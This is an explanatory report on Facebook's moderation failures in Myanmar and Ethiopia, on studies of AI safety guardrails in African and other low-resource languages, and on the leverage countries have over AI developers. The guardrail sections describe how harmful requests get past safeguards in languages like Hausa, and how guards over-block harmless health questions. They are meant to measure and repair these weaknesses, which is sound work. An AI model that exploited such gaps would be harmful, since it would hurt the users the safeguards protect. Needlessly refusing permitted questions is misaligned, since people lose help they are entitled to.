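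In autumn 2021, Facebook posts identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor in the city of Bahir Dar, as a Tigrayan and accused him of links to the Tigrayan rebels. Some posts gave his home address. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, men followed him home from his university and shot him dead. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he had repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts.

In December 2022 he sued Meta in Kenya with Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian who works for Amnesty International, and the Katiba Institute, which had also brought the Worldcoin case. According to allAfrica, they allege that Facebook's recommendation system amplified hateful posts during the war, and they want a $2.4 billion fund for victims. Gathimba writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing posts because removals could reduce user engagement. Gathimba also writes that Ethiopian groups in Facebook's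 trusted partner programme complained that the company was complacent when they reported posts.

Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no power over a company that isn't registered in Kenya, and that under Facebook's terms of service the dispute belonged in an American court. It had also challenged Kenyan jurisdiction when content moderators sued it there, according to *Court says our case challenging Facebook’s algorithm spreading death and hate speech* (2025) by Foxglove, a British legal group that supports the claimants.

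The High Court rejected Meta's argument on 3 April 2025, because Facebook posts were being reviewed at a centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed the case. It also held that the case raised serious enough questions about fundamental rights to need several judges, and sent it to the Chief Justice to appoint them. The ruling allowed the claimants to sue in Kenya but did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong. According to Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025), Meta asked for permission to appeal. In November 2026, almost four years after the filing, the parties were still arguing over whether the claimants could add new evidence.

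The basis for the ruling could discourage companies from hiring reviewers locally. Kenyans and Ethiopians were able to sue in Nairobi because the contractor Sama moderated Facebook posts at a centre there until March 2023. A company that reviewed African posts only from California would have been harder to sue there. Gathimba also argues that the Kenyan government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs.

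### Who got Facebook to change

The timing suggests a likely cause for each of the main changes, though several pressures overlapped in 2018.

| Change | Most likely cause | Harm by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About four Burmese speakers by 2015 | More users, and warnings from activists | Deadly riots in Mandalay in 2014 |
| Pledge in April 2018 to hire dozens more | UN statements in March and a US Senate hearing | 700,000 refugees and thousands of deaths |
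| Admission on 15 August 2018 of being "too slow to respond" | The Reuters investigation | The same |
| Ban on the army chief on 27 August 2018 | The UN report published that day | The same |
| Cut in removals worldwide from January 2025 | American politics and Zuckerberg's own views | – |

The UN has the strongest claim to have changed Facebook's conduct. The company left the army chief's account up throughout the army's 2017 operation but removed it within hours of the UN report. The senators' influence is harder to judge, because Zuckerberg made his pledge to them but most of the April hearing was about the misuse of personal data.

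Staff mattered mostly as sources. Stecklow got his figures for 2014 and 2015 from messages in a private chat group for employees, and few outsiders would have known about the language gap in Ethiopia without Haugen. The published accounts show no role for investors in any of these changes. Meta has paid legal fees and suffered some embarrassment over the Kenyan case, but no judge has yet ordered it to change a safeguard.

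Local law did not help in Myanmar, and giving the government more leverage could have made things worse. The military was behind the hate campaign, so it did not want better moderation. After its coup in February 2021, it blocked Facebook, which its opponents were using to organise protests. Ethiopia's government was likewise a party to the war in Tigray. The assumption in Premise 4 that people would benefit from their country's leverage is reasonable for malaria advice but much less so for political speech.

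The pressure that worked came late and from abroad. Facebook banned the army chief five years after the first warnings and a year after most of the Rohingya had fled. Because so much of the pressure came from foreigners, Myanmar also had little protection when US priorities changed in 2025.

### Where chatbots differ

A social network mostly spreads what its users write, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers. One Ethiopian partner remembered that Facebook staff answered a complaint by saying they were not "arbiters of truth". An AI developer can't easily say that when its own model gives the wrong dose for a malaria medicine. A guardrail can also stop a bad answer before anyone reads it, while Facebook usually reviewed posts after publication.

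A chatbot's answer normally reaches one person, so it can't stir up a crowd unless someone copies it elsewhere. A repeat of Myanmar is therefore more likely to involve people using AI to write posts for a social network than a chatbot radicalising people one at a time. But a chatbot's mistakes are also harder to find because its conversations are private. Stecklow's team could find more than 1,000 hateful posts because they were public, and the UN mission could point to particular pages. A chatbot's conversations stay on the developer's servers, so outsiders who test it have to guess what people ask. The pressure that worked on Facebook relied on public evidence, which will be harder to collect about chatbots.

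The comparison with Facebook may be too pessimistic about language. Facebook took four years to go from one Burmese-speaking reviewer to 99, and each could read only a limited number of posts a day. A new model can improve in dozens of languages at once, and today's models process misspellings and mixed scripts far better than the filters of 2018 did. A model that handles Burmese well can still give unsafe answers in it, so Burmese speakers still have to check. But they can test each new version with the same few hundred questions, which is far less work than reading everything that 20 million people post.

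## How well AI guardrails work in low-resource languages

Researchers have tested AI guardrails in more than a dozen African languages, mostly in 2026. Small models that anyone can download handle dangerous requests much worse in Hausa or Wolof than in English. The best commercial models do almost as well in these languages as in English, and some models do worse in English. Most of the tests check whether a model declines a harmful request, such as one for help with a scam, rather than whether its medical advice is right.

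### Why safety learned in English may not carry over

The amount of text available for training varies widely between African languages. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one large collection of web text contains about 2,400 megabytes of Swahili, 630 of Hausa, 88 of Oromo and only 5 of Wolof. Oromo has about half as many speakers as Hausa but a seventh as much text. Models also split text into fragments, and words in rarer scripts, or with many prefixes and endings, often break into small pieces whose meaning is harder to learn. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that most attributed poor transfer of safety training to these disadvantages.

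Safety training is rare outside English, and it is less effective in low-resource languages. *LSR* (2026), which introduces a set of safety tests for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that training on human ratings cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages and 20% in low-resource ones. At those rates, a model that answered 40 of 100 harmful requests before training would answer 22 afterward in English and 32 in a language like Hausa.

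Developers can translate their English safety examples, but translation may remove the harm that a model is supposed to learn to refuse. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, asked native speakers to check a widely used set of translated test prompts. In the Chinese version, a question about drugging someone's drink had become one about secretly drinking it. Training a model on that translation would teach it to refuse the wrong request.

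Translating English safety examples into other languages can miss local harms. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, responded in Hausa by recommending toxic local products as safe for people. English safety examples are unlikely to mention those products.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the problem inside the models. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference is known as the refusal direction, because earlier research had linked it to a model's decision to refuse. They made the same calculation in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English direction each language retained:

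retained share = (E · L) ÷ (E · E) × 100%

E is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in English, L is the same difference in the other language, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Real models use thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If E is (10, 0) and L is (0.1, 4), then E · L is 1 and E · E is 100, so the language retains 1%. The model still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in that language, but the difference barely affects its signal for refusing.

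The retained share was below 10% in nearly every combination of model and language. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%. For Hausa, it was about 1% in one model, Qwen 2.5, and slightly negative in two others. The researchers also had native speakers rewrite the translated prompts with local idioms and settings, and the models represented the two versions almost identically. Language therefore seems to have been a bigger obstacle in these models than cultural setting.

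These results are based on the internal numbers of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, rather than on the models' answers. A model that hardly understands Hausa would also show a weak signal, so the measurement can't distinguish poor safety training from a poor grasp of the language. Lemofouet and colleagues cite another study that found a shared refusal direction across languages in which models had received safety training. Both results could be true if the signal carries over only to languages that a model already knows fairly well.

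### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a question in Bengali. The model may be weak in every language, the question may be hard to recognise as harmful, or something may have gone wrong in Bengali in particular. A simple failure rate mixes these causes together. Zhang and colleagues separated them with a method from educational testing, where examiners use it to tell a weak student from a hard question:

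P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers give probabilities closer to 100%. The table defines the other symbols and gives invented values for one model and one prompt.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| θ | The model's general robustness | 2.0 |
| δ | How much better or worse this model is in Bengali | −0.3 |
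| β | How hard the prompt is in English | 0 |
| γ | How hard Bengali is for models in general | 0.2 |
| τ | How much harder this prompt is in Bengali than the other terms predict | 1.8 |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | 1 |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, so the sum is 2 and the chance of a safe answer is 88%. The general effects of Bengali lower the sum to 1.5 and the chance to 82%. Adding τ lowers them further, to −0.3 and 43%. Most of the fall in this example comes from τ, which is specific to one prompt in one language, so more general safety training in Bengali might not fix it.

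Zhang and colleagues found a real case like this. An English prompt asked how to hot-wire a car. The Bengali version had a τ of 8.2, one of the highest in the study, and only 43% of the answers counted as safe. A native speaker then found that the Bengali prompt asked how to heat a car, so some of the answers counted as unsafe may have been harmless advice about a cold engine.

Such mistranslations caused some of the most extreme results, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. The gaps were largest for theft, weapons and other physical crimes. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of τ and saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. One such prompt was a request for a person's American Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries.

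The researchers tested 16 commercial models on 315 prompts, each in ten languages. They ran most of the models at four levels of the setting that controls how varied the answers are, which made 61 configurations, and asked each question ten times. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the answers, about 1.9 million in total.

The researchers expected failures to be most common in the study's low-resource languages, which were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. This count makes the pattern look more general than it is, because configurations of the same model behave alike. When the researchers counted each model once, English was the weakest language for six of the 16 models.

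Grok accounted for most of the effect, giving unsafe answers to 22% of the English prompts and 12% of the Bengali ones. The researchers checked whether Grok only seemed safer in Bengali because it hadn't understood the questions. They found signs of incomprehension in 2% of its answers across English and the three low-resource languages, and correcting for these changed the failure rates by less than a percentage point. They also read 300 answers themselves and saw detailed help in English alongside short refusals in the other languages. DeepSeek's reversal matters much less in practice because the model gave unsafe answers to only about 3% of prompts overall.

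Nobody has explained the reversal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies may have trained their models to balance helpfulness and caution differently. The test prompts were also originally in English, and an English speaker's way of asking for something harmful may work best in English. However, the pattern appeared again in a second set of prompts, including in some GPT configurations that hadn't shown it before.

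Answers in low-resource languages also varied more from one try to the next. A tester who asks each question once in Swahili could therefore record a refusal to a question that the model answers for the next user.

### AfriGuard

AfriGuard, which Azime and colleagues published in October 2026, starts from African situations instead of English prompts. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yorùbá and isiZulu, with about 2,000 prompts in each.

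The researchers drew up ten categories of harm from an existing American test, the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, and African work on AI policy. They had xAI's Grok 3 write about 500 scenarios for each language, set in countries where people speak it. They chose Grok partly because other models sometimes refused to write about sensitive subjects. Three native speakers rated whether each scenario was plausible and true to local life. They approved almost all the scenarios in nine of the languages, but only about 85% in Wolof.

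Grok next wrote two harmless and two harmful prompts for each scenario. In one scenario, criminals pretend to be the UN refugee agency to collect donations for refugees in Goma, in eastern Congo. A harmless prompt asks how to register a charity there, and a harmful one asks for the text of a scam email. Because the harmless and harmful prompts share a setting, a model can't pass by refusing everything that mentions refugees. Three native speakers labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe. Google Translate translated the prompts into African languages, and native speakers corrected the translations.

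The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, grade whole answers from ten models on how they handled the risk and on the quality of their language. Each score is an average of those grades on a scale from 0 to 100, so a score of 96.7 doesn't mean that 96.7% of the answers were safe.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Gap | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
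| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.1 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 22.3 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.6 | 70.0 | 19.4 | 39.7 | 68.0 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 30.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 19.8 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
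| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 35.9 | 24.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 43.8 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The first two are commercial models that run on their developers' servers, and the rest are open-weight. Safety and language quality fell together. Llama 3.1 8B wrote decent English but hardly usable text in the African languages, and it had the largest safety gap. GPT-5.6 Luna's language quality fell by about 13 points, but its safety score fell by only two.

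OpenAI made both the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model with the highest score, so the scores could be biased in that model's favour. The researchers chose Sol because only 0.1% of its judgments on harmful African-language prompts failed or were blocked, compared with 36% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 71% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Human reviewers in Amharic, Swahili and Yorùbá agreed with 87% to 96% of Sol's labels. This suggests the judge is generally reliable, but the check covered only three languages and might not reveal a small bias.

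Zhang and colleagues regraded some answers with judges from other companies, which gives an idea of how large such a bias could be. When a Gemini model replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, the failure rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rose from 6.5% to 7.8%, while those of the Grok and DeepSeek models fell slightly. With a Claude judge, all three rates rose, and GPT-4o mini's reached 9.7%. The two studies score answers differently, but a bias of a few points wouldn't account for Luna's 14-point lead over Gemini. Sol also gave low marks to GPT-OSS 20B, another OpenAI model.

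### Garbled answers that pass for refusals

A small model asked in Wolof for a scam email might repeat half of the question and then break off. A test that looks only for harmful answers would count this as safe. Azime and colleagues call it *incidental non-assistance*, and their judge records it separately from a proper refusal, in which the model recognises the problem and clearly declines or suggests something better. They often found incidental non-assistance in African languages.

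It matters whether a model refuses to write a scam email in Wolof or is unable to, because inability stops protecting people as the model improves. If a developer teaches it better Wolof without more safety training, it may write the email fluently. Poor Wolof also affects people with ordinary questions, since a model that can't write the email probably can't explain how to register a charity either.

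Counting refusals can mislead in two opposite ways. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, a model with no extra training in Hausa seemed very safe because it refused so often, but almost all its refusals were of poor quality. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yorùbá and Nigerian Pidgin, two Llama models and an older multilingual model, Aya 101, refused many English prompts but no Yorùbá ones. This does not necessarily mean that their safety training failed completely, because where the measured harm was low, the models had often not understood the question.

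The study recommends reporting any figure for refusals or harm together with how often the model understood the prompt. The comprehension figure would be especially useful to a government buying a chatbot, because it would help distinguish a supplier whose model refuses well from one whose model writes nonsense.

### Guard models

Many guard models are small and learned mainly from English examples, so they could have the same weakness as the chatbots they protect.

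*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guard models and seven general ones. The test started from questions Google had collected from 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. One question was about young Nigerian smokers who believe their age protects them from the health risks. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules on how a chatbot should respond in that country. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them, and the guard model had to tell which was which.

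The researchers translated the rules and conversations into ten African languages and compared three arrangements. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | All in English | English rules, African-language conversation | All in an African language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
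| NeMoGuard 8B (guard) | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (guard) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B (guard) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B (guard) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (guard) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B (guard) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (general) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 671B (general) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

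NeMoGuard and Llama Guard apply fixed categories of harm, a disadvantage in a test about local rules, and both did badly even in English. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which can read new rules each time, did much better. Larger models usually made fewer mistakes, but the 120-billion-parameter guard did far worse than the 20-billion-parameter one when everything was in an African language. Abdullahi and colleagues suspect that heavy safety training in English had made the larger guard less flexible.

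Most models did better when the rules stayed in English. A Nigerian operator might therefore get better results by writing its rules in English, even if all its users write in Igbo. But machine translation may have caused part of the difference. Before filtering, the translated Igbo rules averaged 43 out of 100 for quality, while the conversations averaged 92. The researchers removed translations that scored below 70, a threshold they had set with one native speaker in each of four languages. They dropped an eleventh language, Tumbuka, because almost none of its translations were usable.

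AfriGuard includes a simpler version of this task, in which a model labels a prompt as safe or unsafe. Nearly half of the guard models had F1 scores of 53 or lower in African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the others more often flagged harmless ones. Commercial chatbots did well, as did AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open-weight model with extra training on African text, which scored 91.

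AfriqueQwen scored only 55 for safety when it had to answer the prompts itself. Similarly, Llama 3.3 70B was among the better judges of African-language conversations in UbuntuGuard but never refused a prompt in the Yorùbá study. Both models can apparently recognise harm in a language but often fail to act on it. An operator could run such a model twice, first to check the question and then to answer it, although this would cost more.

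Models were much worse at naming the kind of harm, and none in AfriGuard scored above 60 when choosing among the ten categories. They did worst on ethical risks, such as manipulation that isn't illegal, and on systemic risks, such as sabotage of infrastructure. A filter can block a prompt without categorizing it correctly, but a helpline that sends threats of violence to one team and fraud to another needs the right category.

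Guard models could also help social networks such as Facebook, which has a shortage of reviewers in Ethiopia. Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*, tested five families of language models on hate speech in Oromo, Amharic and Tigrinya. The models performed well in English and significantly worse in all three Ethiopian languages. A company that replaced its Tigrinya-speaking reviewers with a model would probably miss more Tigrinya hate speech than the English results suggest.

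### Harmless questions that get blocked

Guardrails can also fail by blocking harmless requests. When Claude Fable 5 served as a judge for AfriGuard, its judgments failed or were blocked for 3% of the harmless English prompts and 11% of the harmless African-language ones. This suggests that its safeguards are more likely to mistake a harmless prompt for a dangerous one when it is in an African language than when it is in English. But Claude was grading answers, not chatting with users, so the result doesn't show how often it refuses harmless questions in Hausa.

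Test scores understate this problem because half of AfriGuard's prompts are harmful, while most people ask chatbots ordinary questions. Suppose a guard model catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 10% of harmless ones. On AfriGuard, nine out of ten prompts it blocked would be harmful. But if only ten of every 1,000 real questions were harmful, the guard would block nine of those and 99 harmless ones, so more than nine out of ten blocked questions would be harmless.

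Wrongly blocking questions does the most damage in a health service. Questions about overdoses, abortion or a violent husband contain words that a crude filter associates with harm, and a Hausa speaker who can't get an answer in Hausa may have no other language to try. An operator could set a less strict threshold for a health chatbot, or have the filter send doubtful questions to a nurse. To choose a sensible threshold, it would need to test the filter on a representative sample of real Hausa questions.

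### Why the studies differ

Zhang and colleagues report much more reassuring results than AfriGuard, partly because they pass a model unless it helps with something harmful. AfriGuard's judge also requires the model to recognise the risk, and to be useful when the prompt is harmless, so it can fail a vague or broken answer that Zhang and colleagues would pass.

The two studies also tested different languages. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese are low-resource compared with English, but models perform far better in them than in Wolof or Twi. Zhang and colleagues tested only commercial models, while eight of the ten models whose answers AfriGuard graded were open-weight. Both studies found that recent commercial models keep most of their safety when used in low-resource languages.

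Among open-weight models, size helps. Google's Gemma 4 31B had a gap of 19 points on AfriGuard, compared with 36 points for the smaller Gemma 4 E4B. But size can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.3 70B refused nothing in Yorùbá. In the same study, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap commercial model from about the same time, understood the prompts well and seldom gave harmful help in English, Yorùbá or Pidgin.

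Training on African text probably matters as well. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B had less than half the safety gap of the same-sized Qwen3.5 4B. The gap was smaller partly because AfriqueQwen3.5 scored eight points lower in English, but it also scored almost 15 points higher in African languages.

The best models' guardrails have improved in low-resource languages. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, complied with up to 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, against less than 15% in high-resource ones. Three years later, GPT-5.6 Luna's AfriGuard score fell by two points in African languages. The smallest models show much less sign of progress. Qwen3.5 4B is about two years newer than Llama 3.1 8B but scored only four points higher in African languages.

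All of these studies depend on automated judges, whose command of the languages varies. In 2025, government AI institutes led by Singapore's, with Kenya among the participants, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, and compared automated with human grading. They found that the judges' reliability and the models' safeguards both varied between languages. The study of Yorùbá and Pidgin concludes that automated judges can't yet replace native speakers. AfriGuard's human checks were more favourable to its automated judge, perhaps because that judge was much newer, but agreement was still lowest in Yorùbá.

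Premise 3, that guardrails are weaker in the languages people speak in these markets, is therefore well supported for small open-weight models. The best commercial models refuse harmful requests nearly as often as they do in English, at least in the larger African languages. This difference matters for services built on open-weight models, such as Nigeria's GovGuide, which runs on Llama. Such a service may use a newer and larger Llama than the one that did worst on AfriGuard, or add its own filters, but its operator can't assume that the model's English safety scores apply in Hausa.

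### Repairs that worked

Azime and colleagues used part of their data to train their own guard model. It has 270 million parameters and performed about as well as ShieldGemma 9B, a Google guard model more than 30 times its size. A model that small can run on an ordinary computer, so a clinic or a small company could realistically use it. The team tested the guard on scenarios it had not seen, but Grok had written those as well. Real users' questions will differ more from the training data, so the guard may do worse on them.

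They also trained two small chatbots on harmless questions paired with helpful answers and harmful questions paired with refusals. Each training run needed only one high-end processor. The training raised safety scores in African languages from 51 to 74 for AfriqueQwen3.5 4B and from 50 to 69 for Tiny Aya Earth. Many of the garbled answers became proper refusals. However, the training also lowered AfriqueQwen's score for cultural understanding from 58 to 48.

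A second version of the examples changed the format slightly, requiring the model to state whether the prompt was safe and name the category of harm before it answered. This helped Tiny Aya Earth almost as much as the first version had, but AfriqueQwen's safety score fell to 39, below where it had started. Developers therefore need to test each model again after a repair, even if the same repair worked on a different model.

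*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* presents a set of 10,000 prompts translated into Hausa. People corrected 3,000 of the translations, and the other 7,000 are uncorrected machine translations. Training a model to imitate good answers made its refusals more fluent and accurate, and adding the uncorrected translations helped considerably. Training it instead on pairs of better and worse answers made it more precise about when to refuse but badly damaged its Hausa, and more data did little to prevent that. No version was best at all three of safety, helpfulness and fluency.

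Lemofouet and colleagues describe similar repairs for Asian languages. SEALGuard, a guard model trained on 266,000 prompts from Southeast Asia, blocked harmful requests 48% more successfully than Llama Guard. LionGuard 2, built for Singapore's mix of languages, did better than commercial filters, but adding plain machine translations to its training data made it worse. This seems to contradict the Hausa result, but Singapore's developers already had plenty of local text, while in Hausa a rough translation may be better than nothing.

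Better examples can also make up for having fewer of them. For Hindi, 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Where a language has almost no examples, translating the user's text into English and checking the translation usually works better than using a multilingual filter. This approach suits languages that translation software handles well, but would probably fail for Tumbuka.

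Another method needs no examples in the new language. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* observes that models comply with requests in Yorùbá, Igbo, Igala and Hausa that they refuse in English. The method calculates the refusal direction from English prompts and applies it to the model's internal numbers as it answers. It requires no retraining, and its main version worked on four kinds of model. Because the method makes a model more likely to refuse, an operator would want to check that the model still answers harmless questions before using it in a health service.

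Local developers may also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they teach it a new language. Lemofouet and colleagues cite research in which this happened even though the new text was harmless. A start-up that downloads a model and improves its Hausa should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards.

Safety tests in low-resource languages are becoming easier to get. In March 2026, GSMA and Zindi, an African data-science platform, invited people to find weaknesses in language models. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, 320 people sent in more than 42,000 attempts, and in July the organisers published the 4,216 that passed their checks. Coverage of each language depended on who took part. In GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, a third of the tests are in Swahili, a fifth are in Hausa, and 3% are in Akan, a group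 of dialects that includes Twi.

None of this is expensive for a large developer. Developers also have their own reason to do it, because anyone in the world can exploit a weakness in any language. AfriGuard's data is public, so Google could use it now to test AI Mode in Hausa.

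## Safety leverage: who can make an AI developer change its safeguards

Nigerian law doesn't require Google to test AI Mode in Hausa, so a health official who wants such a test needs another way to influence the company. She could threaten to restrict AI Mode, appeal to a government that controls something Google needs, put conditions on a company that distributes AI Mode, offer knowledge that Google lacks, or publish AI Mode's worst answers.

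### Five sources of leverage

A government has leverage because it controls access to its market. It can fine a service or block it, as the Philippines blocked Grok and India blocked TikTok. The threat works best when the developer would lose a lot of money and the country could manage without the product.

The United States and China mainly control the supply of AI, because most of the leading developers are based there. A developer can leave Nigeria much more easily than its home country, so a safeguard in American or Chinese law is hard to avoid. Governments can also restrict the advanced chips and cloud computing that developers need. American limits on chip sales to China have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of their Chinese rivals, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But the US government uses those limits for national security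 and has little reason to make them depend on whether AI models give safe health advice in Hausa.

A country can gain some control over supply by hosting data centres. OpenAI is adding computing capacity in India, starting at 100 megawatts, with HyperVault, a data-centre business of the Indian group TCS (杨, 2026, *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场*). Indian officials could inspect that site or shut it down, but OpenAI could probably still serve Indian users from data centres elsewhere.

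Companies and ministries that provide a chatbot to users have leverage too. Jio could refuse to renew its free Gemini offer until Google shows how the model handles medical questions in Hindi, and India's telecoms regulator could push Jio to do so. A ministry buying a chatbot for schools can refuse to sign the contract, but this gives it leverage only over the product being bought.

Developers also need local knowledge. Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push* describes free subscriptions in India partly as a way to learn how Indians speak and what they ask. People provide most of that information by using the product, so a government can't easily withhold it. The judgement of a nurse who speaks Hausa and knows Nigeria's malaria guidelines is harder to get. A health ministry could in principle trade a good set of test questions for a promise to fix the failures. The AfriGuard researchers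 gave their questions away, so no one can trade them for such a promise, but they make it easier for every developer to improve.

Anyone with evidence can use publicity to put pressure on a developer. Facebook banned Myanmar's army chief within hours of a critical UN report, after years of quieter warnings. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of malaria medicine is less shocking than calls to murder on Facebook, but a newspaper could print the chatbot's safe English answer beside its dangerous Hausa one. The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2021) pointed out in *The European Union in a globalised world* that some companies can't risk suggesting that they look after other customers less well than Europeans. Even a small country can therefore use publicity to embarrass a large developer.

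### When a developer complies

According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), a company facing a strict new rule first decides whether to stay in the market. If it stays, it then decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or only where the rule applies.

In its simplest form, the first decision depends on whether

revenue at stake > cost of complying

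where the revenue is what remains after the cost of running the service. The table applies this to invented figures. Each country is worth $20 million a year to a developer, and the test that the countries want costs $30 million a year.

| Invented case | Revenue at stake | Cost of complying | Developer's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One country | $20 million | $30 million | Leaves |
| Three countries, each with its own test | $60 million | $90 million | Leaves all three |
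| Three countries that accept one shared test | $60 million | $30 million | Complies |

The developer would still accept the shared test if one country dropped out and let it in without testing, because the other two markets would be worth $40 million. If two countries dropped out, the developer would abandon the third market. Each government is therefore tempted to let the others insist on the test, since its citizens would benefit from the improvements anyway.

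If the $30 million were a single payment, a developer that expected to stay in the country for more than 18 months would pay it. A developer may also refuse a demand it could easily afford because it fears that fifty other governments will make similar ones.

The hypothetical test costs far more than most of what a health ministry would want. If a few hundred questions in Hausa cost $200,000 a year to write, run and grade, a market worth $1 million would justify the expense. A small country can improve its chances by asking for something cheap and specific, such as published results for ten common illnesses, instead of a separate approval process.

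### Many users, little revenue

India now has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, according to OpenAI's India head, Prabhjeet Singh. He also called turning that use into paid subscriptions a challenge (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026). The number of Indian users had doubled since January.

India's share of generative AI app downloads is far larger than its share of spending. The country accounted for 16% of the world's 3.8 billion downloads in 2025 but less than 1% of in-app spending, according to Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026). On those figures, a download in India brought in at most about a nineteenth as much as one elsewhere. The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads* puts the country's share of downloads at nearly 20%, which would make the gap wider.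 By contrast, Americans had made only 10.3% of ChatGPT installations by the summer of 2025 but accounted for more than 38% of the app's revenue, according to Mathrubhumi's *India tops in ChatGPT installs*.

These figures understate what India is worth to developers. They come from the analytics company Sensor Tower, whose estimates of app revenue leave out advertising, Android app stores other than Google's, and business contracts, which matter in a country with a large software industry. Companies were also giving subscriptions away for part of 2025. Perplexity ended its Airtel offer in January 2026, and OpenAI's free year of ChatGPT Go is no longer available to new customers, according to PoweredbyAI's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users*.

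Developers are also counting on future revenue. An analyst told Outlook Business that 10% or 20% of India's digital users might eventually pay. India had just over a billion internet subscribers in 2025, so 100 to 200 million customers paying $5 a month would bring in $6 billion to $12 billion a year. That guess looks generous for such a price-sensitive market, but even a fraction of that revenue could persuade a developer to accept a demand that its current Indian revenue wouldn't justify. Niger has fewer people and lower incomes, so it can't offer the same prospect.

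### Bradford's five conditions

A strict rule in a rich market may protect people elsewhere even if they have no leverage of their own. Bradford named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article of that title and has since set out five conditions for it. The jurisdiction needs a large consumer market, institutions able to regulate, and the political will to make strict rules. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it worthwhile to behave the same way everywhere, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

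| Condition | The EU and its AI Act | A typical low-income market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large market | Yes, at least 15% of the world's AI market by 2022 estimates | No, and most users pay nothing |
| Regulatory capacity | Substantial, but short of specialists | Usually weak |
| Strict rules | Yes, though the EU has put off many of them | Few that apply to chatbots |
| Targets that can't move | Mostly, because users stay in Europe | Mostly, but some users can get round a block |
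| One version everywhere | Only for some requirements | Only for some requirements |

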